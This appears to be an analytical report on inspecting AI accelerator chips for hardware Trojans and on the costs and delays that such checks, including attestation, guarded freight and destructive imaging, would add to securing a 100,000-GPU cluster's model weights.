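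The X-rays in this method leave the sample intact, but researchers have to cut the sample out of the chip first. The Paul Scherrer Institute's *3D imaging for planar samples with zooming* describes a version called laminography, which tilts the axis of rotation so that a whole chip fits in the machine. The team scanned an area 300 micrometres wide on a 16-nanometre chip to find the part they wanted, then imaged a circle 40 micrometres across at a resolution of 18.9 nanometres. The detailed scan took about two days.

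Smaller laboratory machines produce far fewer X-rays, so they take longer to image fine detail. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (Fonseca, Levine and colleagues, 2026) describes a NIST tool that generates X-rays with an electron microscope. The tool imaged about 1,200 cubic micrometres of a 130-nanometre chip in just over 10 hours, compared with about 240 hours using the previous detector. Its resolution was 75 to 80 nanometres. The researchers had to thin the chip and coat it with platinum, so this method would also ruin a GPU.

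Infrared inspection is gentler because silicon is transparent to near-infrared light, so a camera can photograph the circuit through the back of the chip. On a GPU, the back of the die normally faces the cooler, so a technician could reach it by removing the cold plate and any lid. But the light's wavelength is about a micrometre, which limits resolution to a few hundred nanometres. At that resolution, several cells on a 4-nanometre chip would blur into one spot.

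| Method | Resolution | Time and area | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synchrotron X-rays, cut sample | 4 nm | 40 hours for a tiny piece | Destroys the chip to get the sample |
| Synchrotron X-rays, whole chip | 18.9 nm | About 2 days for a 40 µm circle | Far too slow for a large die |
| Laboratory X-rays | 75–80 nm | 10 hours for about 1,200 µm³ | Needs a thinned chip |
| Infrared through the back | A few hundred nm | Much faster | Too coarse to identify cells |

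Infrared imaging could still help find a substituted die or a large added block. Dorschel and colleagues also cite research on cells with built-in optical markers that would make the cell types distinguishable under an infrared microscope, but a designer would have to include the markers from the start.

### Comparing a chip with a known-good one

Electrical comparison also leaves the chip intact. The inspector runs the same program on a suspect chip and a trusted one and compares their power use, electromagnetic emissions, timing or heat. Extra circuitry uses extra power, so a difference could reveal a Trojan. The test needs no design file, and an operator could in principle repeat it on every GPU.

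Small Trojans are hard to detect with this method. In an extended version of their work, Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues (2014) cite earlier research showing that the method can typically detect a Trojan only if it is at least a thousandth to a ten-thousandth of the size of the design. Even the smaller fraction amounts to 8 million transistors on a chip with 80 billion, whereas Dorschel's backdoor changed two or three cells and added none.

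The power-leaking Trojan shows how faint the signal can be. In the most affected case, one altered gate used about 53 femtojoules more energy per operation. An accelerator that draws 1,200 watts and runs at two billion cycles per second uses 600 nanojoules per cycle, about 11 million times as much. Normal variation between two genuine GPUs would be far greater than the altered gate's extra energy use. An inspector could improve the odds of detecting it by measuring close to one part of the chip while the rest is idle, but would need to know which part to measure.

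The inspector also needs a trusted chip for comparison, and there may not be one if someone altered the masks. One solution is to destroy a few chips under the microscope and, if they match the design, use others from the same batch as references. This would help find a die that someone substituted later, during packaging.

Dorschel and colleagues recommend routine electrical tests because they are inexpensive and do no damage, but only alongside microscope inspection. They did not test whether power measurements would reveal their backdoor.

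### From one square millimetre to a GPU

The Paul Scherrer Institute puts the density of advanced chips at more than 100 million transistors per square millimetre. At that density, a die of 800 square millimetres, close to the largest that chipmaking machines can print in one exposure, would have more than 80 billion transistors. A Blackwell GPU has two large dies.

The imaging time grows with the area. Puschner's team needed 36 hours for 0.962 square millimetres of the 28-nanometre chip, so at the same speed one die would take

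800 × 36 / 0.962 ≈ 30,000 hours

or about 3.4 years on one microscope. A 4-nanometre chip needs sharper images. If each pixel had to be half as wide, there would be four times as many, and the job would take almost 14 years. Twenty microscopes could finish it in about eight months. A specialised machine should be considerably faster than the one the researchers used, so these figures are a rough guide rather than a forecast.

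Whole-chip X-ray imaging is much further from practical. Covering the die would take about 640,000 of the 40-micrometre circles, or around 3,500 years at two days each. If imaging became 40 times faster, matching the gain in usable X-rays that the Swiss team expected from its upgrade, it would still take about 87 years. The resolution would also be too coarse for the smallest features. *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* (Aidukas, Phillips et al., 2025) describes the method as too slow for large-scale inspection. It proposes using the regular structure of chips to take fewer measurements, which would also reduce radiation damage.

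The number of false alarms would grow as well. If half the transistors on the die are in standard cells of ten transistors each, the die has 4 billion such cells. At the false-alarm rate of Dorschel's method on the 28-nanometre chip, about 250,000 of them would be wrongly flagged as replaced. Reviewing each for one minute would take one person about two years of full-time work.

Machine learning could reduce this work by separating dust from real differences, and researchers already use it to recognise cells and vias in microscope images. Ruhr University Bochum reported in 2023 that its researchers expected machine learning to find the changes they had missed. Dorschel's team later found them with ordinary statistics on a laptop. AI makes inspection faster, but even better software cannot separate two types of cell whose images are identical.

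Inspectors could also focus on the parts of the die where a small change would do the most harm, such as the root of trust, the random number generator and the circuits that encrypt memory. If these took up 2% of the die, one microscope could photograph them in about 25 days at the speed of the 28-nanometre test. An attacker who wants to corrupt a model's answers could put the Trojan in the arithmetic circuits instead. Those circuits repeat many times across a GPU, so inspectors could photograph one copy fully and check samples of the rest.

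### How far one destroyed chip can vouch for others

A GPU destroyed for imaging can't go into service, so the imaging is useful only as evidence about the other GPUs. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) points out that destructive imaging has to be part of a "cut-and-choose" procedure. The buyer destroys a random sample of the chips and uses the rest, and the supplier does not know in advance which chips will be destroyed.

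Thoroughly examining a sample chip works well against someone who alters the design file or the masks. Every chip made from those masks would have the same change, so one examination could cover hundreds of thousands of GPUs. The laboratory would need a sample from each set of masks and each factory, because an insider at one plant might alter only that plant's copy.

Inspecting a sample of chips works badly against someone who swaps a few dies at a packaging plant, because the sample will probably miss them, just as random inspection usually misses a single altered server. To find swapped dies, the operator has to rely on packaging records and electrical comparison.

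### Who has the design file

A microscope image is of little use without something to compare it with, and most operators have no access to the layout of the GPUs they buy. The designer has it, and so does the foundry. That leaves few organisations able to run the test:

| Who | What they have | What they lack |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The delivered chips | The design file, and usually the equipment |
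| Foundry | The file and electron microscopes | Independence, since its own staff are suspects |
| Chip designer | The original file and influence over the foundry | Independence, if someone altered the design itself |
| Government or independent laboratory | Independence | The file, unless the designer supplies it |

Google and Amazon are exceptions among operators because they commission some of their own accelerators. For other operators, a government laboratory or an approved private one is the most credible inspector. Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office took part in Puschner's study, so at least one government agency has some experience of this work. Foundries also have relevant skills because they already use electron microscopes to find out why chips fail.

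Designers would be reluctant to hand over a complete layout, but the inspector may not need one. Puschner's team published reduced design files, and Dorschel's team repeated the detection test with them. The files had anonymous cell names, and the comparison needed only each cell's type and position. NVIDIA could supply a similar file without revealing most of the wiring. However, the inspector could miss a Trojan made entirely by changing wires, because this method photographs only the chip's bottom layer.

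The file should come from the designer's own archive rather than the foundry. Otherwise, an attacker who altered the file on its way to the foundry might also give the inspector the altered version, and the chip would match it. A regulator could have the designer deposit a hash of the file before sending it to the foundry, so that the laboratory could confirm it had received the right version. Dorschel and colleagues recommend protecting the file in transit, restricting access to it and logging every change before spending money on microscopes.

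### Trojans in the design itself

Both microscope studies assume that the original design is clean. A chip with a Trojan in its design would match the file and pass, so the only way to find this kind of Trojan is to review the design.

AI may help find Trojans in the code that engineers write to describe most digital circuits, which software then turns into a layout. AI models have already found serious flaws in firmware code that human reviewers missed, and they could search circuit code for logic that responds to an unusual input or has no clear purpose. But firmware flaws are mostly accidents, while a Trojan's author would try to make it look like ordinary logic, so success with firmware is only modest evidence that the search would work. The reviewer would also need the design's source code, which is even more sensitive than a list of cell positions.

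Design review and microscope inspection therefore belong in the one-time review of each accelerator model, rather than in each operator's checks on delivery. The designer would have the design reviewed before production and send the first chips from each set of masks to the laboratory. A licence could let operators open clusters before the laboratory finished, under stricter limits on outgoing data. It could also require the regulator to alert every operator with chips from the same masks if the laboratory found a change that the designer could not explain.

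## What the checks would cost in money and delay

Most of the checks are cheap compared with the hardware they protect. For a cluster of 100,000 accelerators, attestation, guarded freight and inspection would probably cost about half a percent of the purchase price. Delay could cost much more than the checks themselves, because an idle day now costs an operator of that size up to $26 million.

### Which prices are public

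Suppliers rarely publish prices for these checks, so a regulator would have to ask for quotes.

| Item | Public figure |
|---|---|
| Attestation software, per server | None |
| Factory component certificates, per server | None |
| Guarded freight, per rack | None |
| X-ray and laboratory analysis, per board | None |
| Staff time, per rack | None |
| Electron microscope for imaging chips | "Multi-million dollar" |
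| One GPU from a GB300 rack, if destroyed | About $47,000 |
| One GB300 compute tray, if damaged | About $242,000 |

Dell sells a service that checks a server against its factory component certificate. Dell calls the check "low touch" and "low risk", and its product page does not list a price. The software may need more work than "low touch" suggests. Diamond and colleagues, whose tools included prototypes, told organisations to expect "gaps and challenges". The main cost of attestation is therefore likely to be engineers' time.

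The microscope figure comes from a member of the team that compared chips with their design files. He told COMPAMED, a trade fair for medical suppliers, that the method is too complex and expensive to be worthwhile without a concrete suspicion.

The hardware prices come from Data Gravity's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* (2026), published on a venture capital firm's website. It puts the price of a GB300 rack at just under $5 million, based on a review of recent purchase orders. The 72 GPU modules account for about $3.4 million of that, and the compute trays as a whole for about 87%.

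The same orders show that the buyer becomes responsible for a rack at the seller's loading dock, so the buyer already chooses and pays the carrier. This makes guarded freight easier to arrange.

### What the Defense Department has spent

The US defence budget is the best public record of spending on trusted hardware. The Trusted & Assured Microelectronics programme funds much of the work on secure chips at the Defense Department, now called the Department of War. The programme's main budget line totals about $4.5 billion from fiscal 2018 to 2025, based on yearly figures in HigherGov's *Trusted & Assured Microelectronics* and the Department of War's *FY 2027 President's Budget Exhibit R-1* (2026).

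| Budget line | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted & Assured Microelectronics, prototypes | $788 million | $549 million | $157 million |
| Trusted & Assured Microelectronics, system development | $146 million | $133 million | $51 million |
| Defense Logistics Agency, microelectronics technology | $133 million | $363 million | $140 million |

The 2027 request would cut the first two lines by a combined 70% or so. The budget table does not explain why, though one of the programme's largest projects ended in 2026. But the request would roughly double the Air Force's line for anti-tamper technology, from $63 million to $131 million.

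These sums are a poor guide to the cost of checking a chip. According to HigherGov, the programme also pays for access to advanced factories, new packaging methods and radiation-resistant chips for space. Most of that money helps to make suitable chips available, which a buyer of commercial GPUs doesn't need to do.

The Secure Enclave award to Intel was also mainly for production. Intel announced in September 2024 that it would receive up to $3 billion to expand trusted manufacturing of leading-edge chips for the government (Intel, 2024). Less than a year later, the Trump administration turned Intel's government funding into a stake in the company. Fortune (2025) reported that $3.2 billion of the investment would come from Secure Enclave.

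Intel still has to earn this money. It put shares for the government in escrow and releases them as it receives cash for its work on Secure Enclave. In the first half of 2026 it released 13 million shares, and 143 million remained in escrow (Intel, July 2026). If it releases shares in proportion to the payments, Intel received about 8% of the outstanding money in those six months. At that pace, the rest would take another five and a half years.

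Bloomberg Government's *US Government Stake in Intel Has Jumped 300% to $36 Billion* (2026) put the government's paper profit on its whole stake at almost $27 billion in April. This gain is not evidence that the chips are free of tampering, and Intel has not announced large-scale production under the programme. In July, Intel (2026) said it had completed an earlier project, RAMP-C, which began in 2021 and produced working prototypes for defence companies. It said these companies were ready to use Secure Enclave for high-volume manufacturing.

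A contract's headline figure can be much higher than actual spending. GlobalFoundries' ten-year supply deal has a ceiling of $3.1 billion, but the initial award was $17.3 million (GlobalFoundries, 2023).

### A cluster of 100,000 accelerators

A cluster of 100,000 GPUs needs 1,389 GB300 racks at 72 GPUs per rack, with 25,000 compute trays and about 12,500 switch trays. At the price in Data Gravity's purchase orders, the racks would cost about $6.9 billion. The largest buyers pay less. *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%, latest AI systems now cost $7.8 million*, in Tom's Hardware, reported a Morgan Stanley estimate of about $4 million per rack, which would bring the total to $5.6 billion. Neither total includes the building, storage or main network switches.

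The table estimates the cost of the checks. The hardware prices come from Data Gravity. The other prices are assumptions, including $100 an hour for staff.

| Check | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation of every device | 10 engineers for a year at $400,000 each, plus 4 hours on each of 500 false alarms | $4.2 million |
| Factory component certificates | $100 per compute tray | $2.5 million |
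| Guarded freight | 139 truckloads of 10 racks, at $20,000 extra per load | $2.8 million |
| Photographs of every board | Half an hour of staff time for each of 37,500 trays | $1.9 million |
| X-rays, electrical tests and radio scans | 300 compute trays at $10,000 each | $3.0 million |
| Trays broken during inspection | 15 of the 300 | $3.6 million |
| GPUs destroyed in a laboratory | 300 at about $47,000 each | $14.2 million |
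| **Total** | | **$32 million** |

The total is about 0.5% of the purchase price. If every assumed price were ten times too low, the total would rise to about $160 million, or 2.3%. If the inspectors ruined all 300 trays they opened, the loss would be about $73 million, or 1% of the purchase price.

The photographs would take about 13.5 hours of staff time per rack, or $1,350 for a machine that costs $5 million. At that price there is little reason to photograph only a sample.

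Destroying 300 GPUs is the largest cost and the hardest to justify. The GPUs would be used for fairly quick tests, such as opening each package to look for a substituted die. Fully imaging their circuits would cost far more. At the earlier estimate of 3.4 years per die on one microscope, their 600 dies would take about 2,000 microscope-years. Even if a microscope cost only $2 million, finishing within a year would require about $4 billion of equipment, more than half the price of the cluster. Full imaging makes sense only for a few chips from each set of masks, with all buyers of that model sharing the cost.

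The checks will be an even smaller share of the cost of a cluster built with the next generation of hardware. Morgan Stanley expects a Vera Rubin rack to cost about $7.8 million, which would put the cost of 100,000 Rubin GPUs at about $10.8 billion. Each destroyed GPU would cost $55,000 instead of $47,000, but photographing a tray would take no longer.

### The price of an idle day

If a check delays the whole cluster, the operator loses the use of every accelerator. The cost per day is

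number of accelerators × rental price per hour × 24

The result depends heavily on which price the operator uses:

| Price per GPU-hour | What it measures | One idle day |
|---|---|---|
| $10.85 | Market price implied for a B300, the GB300's type of GPU, on November 28, 2026 | $26.0 million |
| $5.45 | Median advertised price for recent GPUs, November 2026 | $13.1 million |
| $2.31 | The owner's cost of hardware, space and power | $5.5 million |

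The first price comes from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). It was about $11.50 a week earlier, and the cost of an idle day has since fallen by $1.6 million. The second comes from Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (2026), which tracks prices at 75 cloud companies. This price is probably too low for this cluster because it covers a group of GPUs that includes the RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card. The third is based on Data Gravity's figures, which spread a rack's installed cost of $5.68 million over five years and add $318,000 a year for data centre space.

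A large operator would probably lose less than $26 million a day because, according to Data Gravity, customers who commit to long contracts pay well below the list price. The H100, an older GPU, also rents for less than its advertised price. In October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gave a median advertised price of $3.53 an hour, but customers were paying $2.74, about a fifth less.

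The lowest figure is also incomplete because it leaves out profit. Rental prices usually fall as newer GPUs arrive, so an operator that starts late will usually earn less, even if it still runs the cluster for a full five years. The figure would be right for an operator that could earn the same income over those five years despite the late start.

The whole $32 million programme costs as much as 30 hours of idle time at the highest price, or about six days at the lowest. An operator could therefore save money by spending more on staff and equipment if that shortened the checks.

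### Which checks would delay the opening

Operators already spend time installing new machines and running them hard to expose early failures, a step called burn-in. A check that fits into this period adds almost no delay, but one that other work has to wait for is on the critical path, the chain of tasks that determines the opening date.

| Task | When it can happen | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|
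| Seals, custody records and serial numbers | During unloading | Hours |
| Board photographs | At the factory, before sealing | Little, with enough staff |
| Attestation, firmware updates and port scans | During installation and burn-in | Little, unless many devices fail |
| X-rays and electrical tests | While staff install the other servers | Little, with spare trays |
| Week-long test of the limit on outgoing data | During burn-in, in the first finished section | None to a week |
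| Regulator's approval | After the last test | Depends on the regulator |

Ten pairs of workers would need about 117 eight-hour days to photograph all the trays. That would be a serious delay if they started after delivery, but an integrator that builds the racks over several months could photograph them during assembly.

X-raying the trays takes more planning. A random sample of 300 trays would come from about 270 racks, leaving a gap in roughly one rack in five. The operator could fill the gaps with spare trays and keep the inspected ones as spares for later repairs. If the operator did not already have spares, buying them would tie up about $73 million. Without spares, ten days in a laboratory would idle at least the 1,200 GPUs in those trays, at a cost of about $3 million. Keeping the entire cluster idle for the same ten days would cost $260 million.

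The containment test, in which an assessor spends a week trying to get data out of an enclave, is the check most likely to be expensive. If the rest of the cluster stood idle meanwhile, the test would cost up to $182 million, more than five times as much as everything in the previous section combined. An assessor could avoid this by testing the first finished enclave while staff install the others. Each later enclave would then need only a short test to confirm that it has the same design and settings as the first.

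A slow regulator could cost the operator more than any of the checks. If the operator waited 30 days for a decision after finishing its tests, the delay would cost about $780 million at the highest rental price and $166 million at the lowest. A licence scheme should therefore set a deadline for decisions and let the operator start using a large cluster one section at a time. The regulator's staff could also review the test logs as they arrive rather than after the last test.

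The delay from a failed check is harder to plan for, because the operator may have to hold a whole delivery until the maker explains the mismatch. The purchase contract could set a deadline for that explanation and require the maker to pay for delays it caused.

### What operators must order years ahead

Operators could meet some requirements only by preparing years in advance. Examples are the security features that Thiergart and colleagues want in accelerators, and cell libraries without lookalike cells.

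The SL5 Task Force wants AI companies to be able to activate its highest level of security within six months of deciding to. That would be possible only if suitable chips and buildings already existed. Preparation can take years, as it did in the RAMP-C project, where Intel and the Defense Department needed almost five years to complete prototypes.

Other requirements can be met by changing the purchase contract, without changing the chip. They include factory photographs, production records for each batch, and the right to test accelerators before accepting them. An operator could ask for these in its next order. It would have much less bargaining power after signing, so a regulator should publish the rules before operators place the orders they cover.

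Licence requirements could therefore take effect on two dates. Checks that work on current hardware could apply to new orders within months, and chip design rules could apply only to accelerators that enter development after the government announces the rules. If both started at once, the design rules would stop new clusters from opening or force the regulator to grant exemptions to everyone.

### Would the rules handicap careful operators?

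Opponents can argue that a licence would slow the operators who obey it, giving their competitors an advantage. A company in a country without such rules could open its cluster weeks earlier and use it to train a better model. The delayed company might be the one that takes safety more seriously. Even the SL5 Task Force says its work has to account for competitive pressure and the need to keep innovating quickly.

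In a tight market, the delayed company might also be unable to rent other computers at a reasonable price while it waits. *The Great GPU Shortage*, by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that helps AI companies find computing capacity, compares trying to rent a cluster to trying to buy drugs.

Limits on suppliers could cost more than the checks. NVIDIA's own products make up more than 92% of a GB300 rack's value, so an operator that insists on extra records has few alternatives if NVIDIA refuses. NVIDIA could also serve less demanding customers first. If the rules raised hardware prices by 1%, a 100,000-accelerator cluster would cost $69 million more, about twice the estimated cost of all the checks. Thiergart and colleagues partly allow for this problem by accepting other protections where the market offers too few suppliers.

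Supporters can reply that the rules would apply to every licensed operator, so domestic rivals would face the same costs. If many large buyers asked for the same records, a supplier would also have less reason to refuse. Operators could lose ten days to foreign rivals, which is about 0.5% of a cluster's five-year life. But an operator that skipped the checks to stay ahead could lose its lead if a rival stole its model weights, which could gain the rival far more than ten days.

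The objection is convincing against slow approvals and against supplier rules that no current product can meet, but it is much weaker against attestation, photographs and guarded freight, which need not delay the opening by more than a few days.

### Which figures would decide it

The checks are worth their price if they prevent enough expected loss. Suppose they cost C, delay the cluster by d days at D per day, and protect against a loss of L. They break even if they reduce the chance of that loss by

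p = (C + dD) / L

C is $32 million in this example, and D is $26 million at the highest rental price. L is much harder to estimate, because nobody publishes a market price for the weights of a leading model. One rough guide is the cost of training the model again. If training used all 100,000 GPUs for 90 days, the total would be about $500 million at the owner's cost and $2.3 billion at the highest rental price.

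| Loss from one theft | No delay | 3 days | 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 6.4% | 22% | 59% |
| $2.3 billion | 1.4% | 4.8% | 13% |
| $50 billion | 0.06% | 0.2% | 0.6% |

If the weights are worth $2.3 billion and the checks cause no delay, the checks have to lower the chance of theft by 1.4 percentage points over the life of the cluster to be worth their cost. That is plausible for a target that interests foreign intelligence agencies, though too little tampering has been publicly documented to confirm it. With a ten-day delay, the checks would have to lower the chance by 13 percentage points. That is hard to believe when they only address hardware tampering, since a thief could still use stolen passwords or bribe staff.

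Training cost is an imperfect measure of the loss. The owner keeps its own copy after a theft, so it may lose less than it spent on training. The public may lose much more if the thief removes the model's safeguards and uses it to cause harm. The $50 billion row is an invented example of such a loss. An operator has little reason to count harm to others when it decides how much to spend on checks. That is the best economic argument for the government to require them.

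The number of days on the critical path is the easiest missing figure to obtain, and it affects the answer more than the price of any single check. A regulator could require the first few licensed operators to record the staff hours, false alarms and lost days that each check caused. The regulator could then publish the averages without revealing anything about a particular site. Blind tests with harmless implants would show how often the checks detect tampering. Estimating the chance that someone will try to tamper with a given cluster would still require judgement, and intelligence agencies are better placed than operators to make that estimate.
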